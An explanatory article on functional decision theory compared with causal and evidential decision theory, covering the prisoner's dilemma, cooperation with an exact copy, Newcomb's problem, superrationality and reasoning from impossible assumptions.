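# Functional decision theory in the prisoner's dilemma and related games

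## The games and the decision theories compared

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how to choose rationally given what one believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for the two standard theories, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT works equally well for an agent deciding alone and for agents who face each other in a game.

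An FDT agent thinks of her choice as the output of a decision procedure, a function that maps her beliefs, goals and situation to an action. She picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including the move of any other player who runs the same procedure or predicts it.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2017 paper on FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2017) presented FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Academic philosophers have been less receptive. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz reported that he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz then publicly explained why he thinks the account is wrong.

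### The prisoner's dilemma

The 2017 paper opens with a prisoner's dilemma, and many of the games in this field are variations on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and each may stay silent or confess. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing is called "defecting".

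In the one-shot version, the players meet once and choose without communicating. Yudkowsky and Soares use large sums of money as the payoffs. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 (R) | $0 (S) |
| She defects | $1,001,000 (T) | $1,000 (P) |

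In the standard notation, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff for defecting alone, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

The dollar amounts represent utility, which is how much the player values each outcome, including any concern she has for the other player. Adding that she is kind therefore doesn't resolve the puzzle. If she valued the other player's million enough to give up her own extra thousand, she would be playing a different game with different payoffs.

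If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $1,001,000 and cooperating pays $1,000,000. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1,000 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more in both cases. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the other player does. Here defection strictly dominates, because it is better in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player needs to know only her own payoffs to reason this way, not whether the other player is rational.

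Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing hers alone. If both players defect, one who switched would drop from $1,000 to nothing. If both cooperate, either can gain $1,000 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, she can raise her payoff from nothing to $1,000 by defecting. Randomising doesn't produce another equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating gives up part of the sure $1,000 gain from defecting. Many game theorists take the equilibrium to be what rational players will do, but Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

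Dominance depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but their sizes matter once a player assigns probabilities to what the other will do. Here, each player gets $999,000 more if both cooperate than if both defect, while defecting against a fixed opponent gains only $1,000. Even a weak connection between the two players' choices can therefore make cooperation attractive to an agent who takes the connection into account, though a stronger connection is needed when the payoffs favor cooperation less.

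### Expected utility under the two standard theories

Dominance reasoning has a well-known failure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he doesn't study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying changes his chance of passing.

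Everyone in this debate accepts the lesson about the student. The quarrel is over which kinds of dependence matter in the same way. The usual tool for stating it is expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by how probable each is if the agent performs the act. Writing Pr for probability, a player in the prisoner's dilemma compares:

- EU(cooperate) = Pr(other cooperates if I cooperate) × R + Pr(other defects if I cooperate) × S
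- EU(defect) = Pr(other cooperates if I defect) × T + Pr(other defects if I defect) × P

The theories read the small word "if" differently.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. She interprets "if" as ordinary conditional probability, so she asks how likely the other player is to cooperate given that she cooperates, regardless of why their choices are correlated.

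Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects are best. A CDT agent holds fixed whatever her act cannot influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, made this precise using the probability of the statement "if I were to do this, that would happen". David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead averaged over hypotheses about the factors outside the agent's influence. These versions agree on problems like the ones here. When two players sit in separate rooms and neither can affect the other, the causal probability that the other player cooperates is the agent's unconditional probability that he will, and it stays the same whichever act she considers.

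The first case is a game against a stranger. The agent thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability p, and that her own choice is no evidence about the stranger's. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × p. Defecting is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT and EDT agents both defect.

For the EDT agent, this result depends on her not treating her own choice as evidence of what a stranger will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on the hypothesis that people often predict others' behavior from their own tendencies. An EDT agent who did that would see her own cooperation as some evidence that the other player will cooperate, which would change her expected payoffs.

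Now let the opponent be an exact copy, often called a twin: someone who runs the same decision procedure on the same input, where both players know it. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates, and given that she defects, the copy certainly defects. For an EDT agent cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. She cooperates. (She must not already be certain of what she will do, since a conditional probability has no value when its condition has probability zero.)

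The CDT agent defects against her copy just as she does against the stranger. She can't causally affect the copy in the other room, so she uses the same probability p that the copy cooperates when calculating the payoff of each choice, and defecting again comes out $1,000 ahead. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000.

The CDT agent can be certain that the two choices will match, but she doesn't use that belief when she compares her options, because her act doesn't cause the match. After both have defected, she will say that she would have received nothing by cooperating, since the copy defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it would be a sign of a good outcome but would not help cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares object that her comparison relies on a case she knows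 to be impossible, in which two runs of the same procedure produce different choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that EDT is enough to win the million against a copy, but they object that EDT agents also respond to correlations that are no use to them. The traditional example is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't reduce her risk of cancer. However, Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it, partly because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

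They put more weight on a case about termites. A truthful and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either her house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays because paying is strong evidence that her house has no termites, even though paying would not get rid of any. CDT and FDT agents do not pay. This case is a better objection to EDT than the lesion because it still works when the agent knows herself perfectly.

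### Newcomb's problem

The debate keeps returning to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, or she can take only the opaque box. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because she calculates its expected value as 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both because the opaque box's contents are already fixed and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case.

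These payoffs have the same structure as those in the prisoner's dilemma. Leaving the visible thousand corresponds to cooperating, taking both boxes to defecting, and the predictor's forecast to the other player's move. Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar players is a pair of Newcomb problems, one for each player. If he is right, the puzzle deserves to be taken more seriously, because people who think alike and have something to gain from each other are common, even though near-perfect predictors with a million dollars to give away are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments by Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez that the two puzzles differ significantly.

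An FDT agent takes one box and cooperates with her copy, as an EDT agent does. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use this agreement to argue that Newcomb's problem cannot show that EDT is flawed, although they think it is. The FDT agent has a different reason for these acts, which rests on subjunctive dependence. Two events are related in this way when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. A twin's move or a competent forecast has this relation to her choice, but a termite infestation does not.

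### The games and the claims made for FDT

The worked examples in the 2017 paper don't fully support the claim that FDT handles games as well as it handles solitary choices. Most of the paper's dilemmas involve one agent and some kind of predictor. The paper discusses the game between twins informally in a few paragraphs, and an election with ten voters in one. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies, which are plans that assign a choice to every observation the agent might make. They say this version differs from the one in the paper in certain multi-agent dilemmas, but they don't explore the difference.

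*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma to opponents that are not exact copies and is the source of the claims below about similar opponents and mixed populations. The other claims come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

| Game | Claim made for FDT |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Both players cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, where two CDT agents receive $1,000 each. |
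| Prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent | The agent takes the similarity into account. If the two decisions are 80% correlated, she expects her cooperation to meet with cooperation with probability 0.8. |
| Prisoner's dilemma in a mixed population | FDT agents cooperate with one another and defect against CDT agents. |
| Games with a predictor, such as Newcomb's problem | The agent takes one box, and an accurate predictor will have filled it. |
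| Trust, as when a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects payment of $1,000 later | The traveller pays once she is safe. The driver can foresee this and gives her the ride. |
| Coordination and bargaining, including threats | Agents who reason about each other's predictions can make credible agreements. A blackmailer who foresees a refusal sends no threat. |
| An election in which voting costs $1,000 and each of ten voters gains $1,000,000 only if all ten vote | FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote. CDT agents stay at home unless they already expect the other nine to turn out. |

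## How functional decision theory evaluates a move

An FDT agent's move in any game depends on what she treats as dependent on her decision procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this relation, called subjunctive dependence, using the example of pocket calculators.

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world each compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one show 7336 can be nearly certain that the other does too, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. They agree because they compute the same function on the same input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the behavior of both machines subjunctively depends on that function. Real calculators can malfunction, for instance when a cosmic ray strikes their circuits, and the more likely this is, the weaker the link.

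Now suppose that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colors are merely correlated, and an FDT agent ignores such correlations when she compares her options.

A scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows depends on it causally, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a special case of subjunctive dependence. It is tempting to think that all subjunctive dependence is causal underneath, since any two calculators on Earth share a long history of mathematics and engineering. Their answer is to imagine one calculator built by humans and another built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The two would still agree. (They take no position on what sort of thing a function is, or whether it exists apart from the machines.)

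The dependence also does not require a second copy of the agent. Levinstein and Soares discuss a story in which Death predicts which city his victim will be in and goes there to meet her. He might make the prediction by looking her up in an appointment book. If the victim is an FDT agent and thinks the book reliably predicts where she will be, she treats its entries as dependent on her decision procedure's output, even if Death has no idea how she thinks.

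### The two formulas

Both theories can be written as operations on a graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined an operation called "do" for causal graphs. To apply do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to a, erases any arrows that run into it, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to state both rules:

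- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the agent's payoff and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar. P stands for her probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. In the CDT rule, Act is something she physically does. In the FDT rule, she sets a variable that stands for a mathematical fact, namely what the FDT procedure returns when given P, G and x. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Her graph therefore needs arrows for logical dependence as well as for causation.

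The FDT rule looks circular, because the agent runs the procedure to find out what the procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she needs only a variable that stands for the output, whose value she need not know yet. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

No physical event can change what a fixed function returns for a given input, so none can have an arrow into the procedure's variable. This gave Levinstein and Soares some difficulty with Murder Lesion, a case in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a despot and also makes them miss. The lesion might override the agent's procedure or leave her with a different one, but it cannot change the function's output. To calculate an answer, they had to add hard-wired impulses that sometimes override the procedure, and they acknowledge that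 filling in the details differently can change the answer.

### Graph surgery in the twin prisoner's dilemma

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) drew graphs of the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. They used updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which Levinstein and Soares say FDT generalizes. In such a graph, the shared procedure is at the top, with arrows to the agent's act and her twin's, and each act has an arrow to the agent's payoff.

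The CDT agent begins by setting her own act to "cooperate". She erases the arrow from the procedure to her act and checks what the act affects, which is only her payoff. The probability p she assigned to her twin cooperating therefore does not change. She then sets her act to "defect", and p again stays the same. Defecting pays $1,000 more, so she defects. If she can foresee this reasoning, she will expect her twin to defect as well and put p close to zero, but defecting will still pay $1,000 more.

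The FDT agent sets the procedure's output to "cooperate". No arrows run into that variable, so she has nothing to erase. She follows the arrows down and finds that her act and her twin's act both become "cooperate", which gives her $1,000,000. Then she sets the output to "defect", which changes both acts to "defect" and gives her $1,000. The first payoff is higher, so the procedure returns "cooperate". She never considers the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, because neither setting of the variable produces them.

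Having worked this out, she is almost certain that her twin will cooperate, but she still doesn't defect to collect the extra $1,000. She expects her twin to cooperate only because she expects the procedure to return "cooperate". When she considers defecting, she supposes that it returns "defect", and in that scenario her twin defects too. She doesn't believe that a signal passes between the two rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about Newcomb's problem. They describe the imagined scenarios as tools for comparing options, like notes on scratch paper.

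In an exchange that MIRI published, an anonymous correspondent suggested that FDT is a way to state ambiguous games precisely rather than a new theory of rational choice, and that ordinary methods would then find the right answer. Soares disagreed and gave the prisoner's dilemma as his main evidence, since game theorists firmly recommend defecting when it is played once. The surgery above gives his view some support, because both agents can use the same graph, with the shared procedure in it, and still choose differently by setting different variables. They would still have to decide which variable to set if the game were described more precisely.

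### Independent opponents

If the opponent is a stranger whose decision procedure is unrelated to the agent's, there is no arrow from the agent's procedure to the opponent's act. Setting the procedure's output then changes only the agent's own act and her payoff. The stranger is equally likely to cooperate whichever output the agent sets, so the FDT agent defects for the extra $1,000, as a CDT agent does.

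The two theories agree in this way whenever only the agent's act and its effects depend on her procedure. A predictor's good record is not enough to make them disagree. Levinstein and Soares imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her procedure does not affect her eye color. By the same reasoning, she would defect against an opponent who cooperates only with brown-eyed players, however well eye color has predicted cooperation in the past. She has to know how her opponent decides, and she may not be able to infer this from the opponent's record alone.

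### Observations and policies

The observation x also enters the two formulas differently. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on x and then sets her act. An FDT agent instead uses x to determine which variable she sets. Her procedure has one output for each possible observation, and she sets the output for x.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma this makes no difference, since neither player observes anything before moving. It matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full take both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

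The FDT agent sets the output that her procedure gives on seeing full boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming she would take the $1,000 if she found the second box empty, Yudkowsky and Soares's model gives these values:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The agent leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. She has not updated her probabilities on what she sees, so her calculation still includes cases in which the box is empty. Soares told MIRI's correspondent, when they discussed the termite letter, that an accurate predictor has to imagine the agent in situations that may never arise, and that what she would do in them helps determine which ones do arise.

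Many people find this hard to accept. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts it among FDT's "very counterintuitive results", since the agent leaves behind money it can see. He is a causal decision theorist, but he sets this objection aside to examine a different one.

In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes for her observation. This matters in some games with several agents. In one such game, two copies of the agent sit in separate rooms, one with a card marked 1 and the other with a card marked 2. Each must press a red or a green button, and each receives $1,000 only if they press different colors.

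An agent who chooses single acts has trouble coordinating with her copy here. The copy with card 1 sets her procedure's output for card 1, but the output for card 2 is a separate variable. If she thinks that output is equally likely to be red or green, each button has an expected value of $500. The copy with card 2 faces the same tie, and if both break it by pressing red, they get nothing. An agent who chooses policies compares four plans. "Always red" and "always green" pay nothing, while "red for 1, green for 2" and the reverse each pay $1,000. The two plans that pay are tied, but copies who break the tie by the same rule will pick the same plan and press different buttons.

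An agent who chooses between acts could also succeed if she already had the right belief about what her copy would press, but her formula doesn't supply that belief.

### Reasoning from impossible assumptions

To work out what would happen if she defected against her twin, the FDT agent supposed that her procedure returned "defect". It actually returns "cooperate", and if it is a fixed function, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. She then has to reason about something that could not have happened. Philosophers call a statement about what would have followed if something impossible had been true a counterpossible.

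David Lewis's 1973 account, the best-known theory of such conditionals, makes every counterpossible true because the "if" clause is impossible, as McCloone, Grützner and Stuart (2022) note in *Counterpossibles in Science*. Timothy Williamson defends this view. If this view is right, "if my procedure returned 'defect', I would get $1,000" is true, but so is "if my procedure returned 'defect', I would get a billion dollars", so an agent cannot use such statements to rank her options.

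Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by giving the agent a graph whose arrows show what changes when the procedure's output changes. The agent can then use the do operation to set that output to each possible move and calculate the results, but someone still has to draw the graph.

Soares and Fallenstein also tried replacing the graph with a search for mathematical proofs. Their algorithm goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it looks for an action for which it can prove "if the agent's program returns this action, she gets this payoff". Take a twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either action earns 3, since the twin defects whenever the agent does. It then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, so it selects cooperation.

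However, the method can fail badly when someone uses it to assess another program. Suppose a program can return High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that it always returns Low. We can then prove that it does not return Medium. In standard logic anything follows from a false assumption, so we can also prove that if the program returned Medium, the payoff would be 3. A search that tries Medium before High will identify Medium as the best action.

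This failure doesn't arise when the program being evaluated is the search itself. If there were a proof that the search would not take some action, there would also be a proof that the action earns the top payoff. The search would then either take that action, contradicting the first proof, or take another that provably earns just as much. But nobody could run the full algorithm, because it needs an oracle to determine whether each proof exists. It also has difficulty with games that involve chance.

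Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid the impossible assumption because they rarely know exactly which function describes how they decide. For them, "what if my procedure returned 'defect'?" can mean "what if the procedure I use, whichever it is, returned 'defect'?", which happens in some possible worlds. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* contains a related proposal, in which an agent's source code depends on her whole policy.

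Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, and concluded that it gains nothing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modeled the function the agent actually uses, so she must also imagine the prediction changing to match. The same difficulty arises with a twin, who still has the old function if the agent imagines changing only her own. She could instead suppose a change in the function they share, but then she is stipulating the connection between them.

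Kocurek grants that an agent who knows her own procedure still faces the problem. His example is artificial agents with access to their source code, the kind of agent for which FDT's developers first wanted a theory. He thinks the problem is solvable even then. Schwarz worries that probabilities might break down under an impossible supposition, because if a statement and its negation could both be certain, their probabilities would add up to two. In response, Kocurek separates the agent's word "not" from the theorist's, so that the agent may accept a contradiction in her own terms while the theorist's description of her probabilities stays consistent.

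### How far the comparison with causal graphs holds

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their use of a ready-made graph by pointing out that a CDT agent needs one too. CDT's formula takes the causal structure of the situation as an input, just as FDT's takes a wider structure. Even the causal graph can be hard to draw because, as Soares and Fallenstein observe, an agent consists of many transistors or neurons, perhaps spread over several machines, and someone has to decide which part of this system counts as "her act".

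Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence that functional decision theory relies on. Someone can test whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch, but she cannot make a fixed function return a different output for the same input to see what else changes. She can get evidence about whether two calculators compute the same function by testing them on many sums, though the question is harder when the two are only similar. Levinstein and Soares add that an agent can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Those probabilities are not enough on their own, because two calculators' colors can match as reliably as their answers without being subjunctively dependent.

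Soares also replied to MIRI's correspondent that a deterministic agent will perform only one act, so a CDT agent who considers the alternatives is imagining things that cannot happen too. This is a fair point against anyone who objects to impossible suppositions as such. Still, the CDT agent's alternatives conflict only with the past or the laws of nature, while the FDT agent's conflict with logic. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

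They describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But an FDT agent who has foreseen her own choice has a harder task, because she already knows which output is impossible, whereas the mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. Kocurek doubts that one graph could work for every problem and suggests building graphs for particular applications, perhaps by letting artificial agents learn which graphs give them the highest payoffs in typical situations.

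## The argument for cooperating with an exact copy

The argument for cooperating with an exact copy has five steps:

1. Both players run the same decision procedure on the same input, and both know this.
2. So their choices will match.
3. So the game can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
4. A player should choose among the outcomes that can occur.
5. Mutual cooperation pays her $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays her $1,000, so she should cooperate.

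Philosophers discussed this argument long before FDT. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) cites Robert Nozick's 1969 dilemma between twins and a 1977 paper in which Lawrence Davis considered players who are alike because both are rational.

### Superrationality

*Metamagical Themas* (1985), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, reprints his June 1983 *Scientific American* column about a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Hofstadter thinks the players' choices will match simply because they are rational, even though they are not copies of each other. If reasoning alone determines an answer, every ideal reasoner in the same situation will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each player prefers that all cooperate, so she cooperates.

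Hofstadter calls such players "superrational". They rely on each other to be rational, and they also rely on each other to rely on everyone's rationality, and so on without end. (Most of the friends on whom he tried a game with many players defected.)

He denies that this involves telepathy or influence over the past. Suppose the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who is about to write 49 for the division, and then corrects it to 39, changes her mind about what the other envelopes contain, but she doesn't think their contents have changed. In the same way, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her opinion of what the other players wrote.

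The comparison with division is incomplete. Each child can find the answer without thinking about the other child, but Hofstadter's players reach theirs by reasoning that their choices will match. The choices would match whether both players cooperated or both defected. A CDT agent thinks that reason favors defecting, so she expects a rational opponent to defect too, and their choices match as Hofstadter said they would. To conclude that the players should cooperate, Hofstadter must also compare only the two outcomes in which their choices match.

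An undated blog post, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes further and claims that the usual assumptions of game theory already make the players replicas. The post argues that if both are rational, selfish and fully informed, they decide in the same way, whatever their other differences. But this works only if there is a single rational way of deciding. An FDT agent and a CDT agent can each think herself rational and make different choices. Exact copies avoid this difficulty because they match even if their shared procedure is bad. Lewis noted that two players might be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality.

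Later game theorists stated the assumption more precisely. Halpern and Pass studied players who believe their strategies are counterfactually interdependent, meaning that each thinks the other might have played differently if she had. Fourny (2017) proved that in symmetric games Hofstadter's superrational outcomes satisfy both criteria that Halpern and Pass defined for such players. The proof assumes that the players hold this belief, but a causal decision theorist will say that players in separate rooms should not.

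### When copies make the same choice

Two copies in separate rooms never have exactly the same experiences. One may have the window on her left, or wear different shoes. The argument still holds if their decision procedure ignores such details, but it matters if one player learns the other's move before choosing. If both players follow the rule "do the opposite of what I predict the other will do", neither can complete the prediction, because each would first have to predict herself. A player who already knew her copy's move, and knew that the two moves would match, would have nothing left to decide.

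Each player also has to know that she faces a copy. A comment on the blog post points out that a player who cooperates with anybody claiming to use FDT invites impostors who make the claim and then defect.

A shared procedure might also have each copy toss a coin, a possibility Hofstadter considered. The coins can land differently, so one copy may cooperate while the other defects. If each player cooperates with probability p, each player's expected payoff in Hofstadter's game is 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1. With the million-dollar payoffs, it is $1,000 + $999,000 × p, which is also highest when p is 1.

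Certain cooperation is the best shared plan only if the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone add up to no more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation (T + S ≤ 2R). Suppose that defecting alone paid $2,500,000 and the other payoffs stayed the same. Copies who were certain to cooperate would still get $1,000,000 each. Copies who each cooperated with probability 5/6 would expect about $1,041,700, because occasionally getting $2,500,000 would outweigh occasionally getting nothing. So the claim that only two outcomes can occur requires copies who don't randomise independently. Two runs of a program that draw the same "random" numbers from the same starting value meet this condition.

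### Lewis's equivalence and the case for defecting

Lewis described the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem in the same terms and concluded that the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems. In both, a player can take a visible $1,000 and may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. She gets it in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000, and in Newcomb's problem if and only if someone predicts that she will leave hers.

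Lewis thinks this last difference is inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as she can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process whose result could justify one. For example, someone could build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes its $1,000. The replica could be an atom-by-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. It could also be another person who faces the same choice, such as her fellow prisoner, though most people would be poor replicas of her.

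Lewis concludes that anyone who would leave the $1,000 when facing a reliable predictor should, for the same reason, cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. He himself would take the $1,000, and he would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain to decide alike.

His reason is the dominance argument: the copy's choice is causally independent of hers, and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever the copy does. A friend who could see the copy's choice and wanted her to leave with as much money as possible would want her to defect, whichever choice he saw. She can work this out without hearing from the friend, so it is hard to see why not knowing the copy's choice should make her cooperate.

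A defender of cooperation can reply that if the friend told the player what he saw, she would have information that her copy lacks. They would no longer have the same input, so she would lose her reason to expect the copy to choose as she does. This explains why actual advice would change the problem, but the causal decision theorist needs only the advice that the friend would give if he could.

Lewis can also accept that two cooperators end up richer than two defectors. He can say that each cooperator received a million dollars because her partner cooperated, and that she could have had another thousand by defecting. Whether higher earnings count in favor of a decision theory is a separate dispute.

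Leslie (1991) thought Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which his double throws a stone whenever he does. He can get a bird killed in the other half just by throwing a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it isn't causation, but considers it just as good for ensuring that something happens. A causal decision theorist can agree that the double will throw the stone and still deny that this is a reason to throw one.

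### Which outcomes a player should compare

The weakest step in the argument is the principle that a player should choose among the outcomes that can occur. If the shared procedure is deterministic, only one outcome can occur. If it returns "defect", for example, mutual cooperation is as impossible as defecting alone, and a player who took the principle literally would have no alternatives to compare.

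A defender of cooperation therefore has to say what a player should hold fixed while she considers her options. If she holds fixed that the two choices match, she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. If she holds her copy's choice fixed, she gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever that choice is. Both sides can agree on every fact about how the copies work and still disagree about what she should hold fixed.

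The economist Ken Binmore called the argument for cooperation "the fallacy of the twins" in *Playing Fair* (1994). On his view, players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, so all four outcomes are possible. If something forces their choices to match, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma and are simply choosing between a good outcome and a bad one.

This objection would succeed if the two players' buttons were wired together. But nothing outside a copy stops her from pressing either button, and the payoff table still has four entries. The choices match because the same procedure produces both. Even if one refuses to call this game a prisoner's dilemma, a player in it still has to decide what to do.

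The case for cooperation looks strongest when the players are programs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) opens with a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code. If the code is deterministic and both agents receive identical data, they will produce the same output however far apart they are. If one plans to cooperate but switches to defecting at the last moment, the other will switch too, so neither can earn the $1,001,000 payoff for defecting while the other cooperates.

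Suppose that one of these agents follows CDT and is 95% sure that her copy will defect. She values cooperating at $50,000 and defecting at $51,000. Defenders of cooperation object that she should expect neither amount, because she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. A causal decision theorist can answer that the two values are meant to compare the acts while holding the copy's choice fixed, not to predict what she will get, and that defecting pays $1,000 more whichever choice the copy makes.

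The blog post makes the same objection without using a copy. A player chooses a red or a blue voucher. A buyer named Carol pays $10 for a voucher from anyone who chose blue and $1 for a voucher from anyone else, plus $5 if the voucher is red. Blue is therefore worth $10 and red is worth $6, so everyone takes blue. Another buyer, Dave, offers the same prices, but he works out which voucher the state of the universe a day earlier would cause the player to choose, and never looks at the choice itself.

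If the universe is deterministic and Dave makes no mistakes, blue still brings $10 and red still brings $6. But a CDT agent cannot affect yesterday's universe, so she treats Dave's first payment as settled and takes red for the extra $5. The post treats the two offers as plainly equivalent. The example shows vividly what an agent loses by holding the past fixed, though it doesn't refute someone who accepts that loss. Lewis's reason for defecting applies unchanged to Dave's offer.

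Schwarz doesn't find the software case or any other version persuasive. He calls FDT's recommendation to cooperate with a twin "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. He also describes another way to build agents who cooperate. In his version, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years.

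Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve a total of two years in prison if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and a CDT agent with these preferences would stay silent. An engineer might find this useful, but it doesn't answer the original question because it changes the payoffs.

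### Why the twin case does not favor FDT over EDT

EDT and FDT agents both cooperate with a copy, so the game gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other. It is also surprisingly hard to change the opponent so that the two agents choose differently. For example, if the opponent cooperates only with brown-eyed players, an EDT agent who knows that her eyes are blue learns nothing more about his move from her choice, so she defects, as an FDT agent does.

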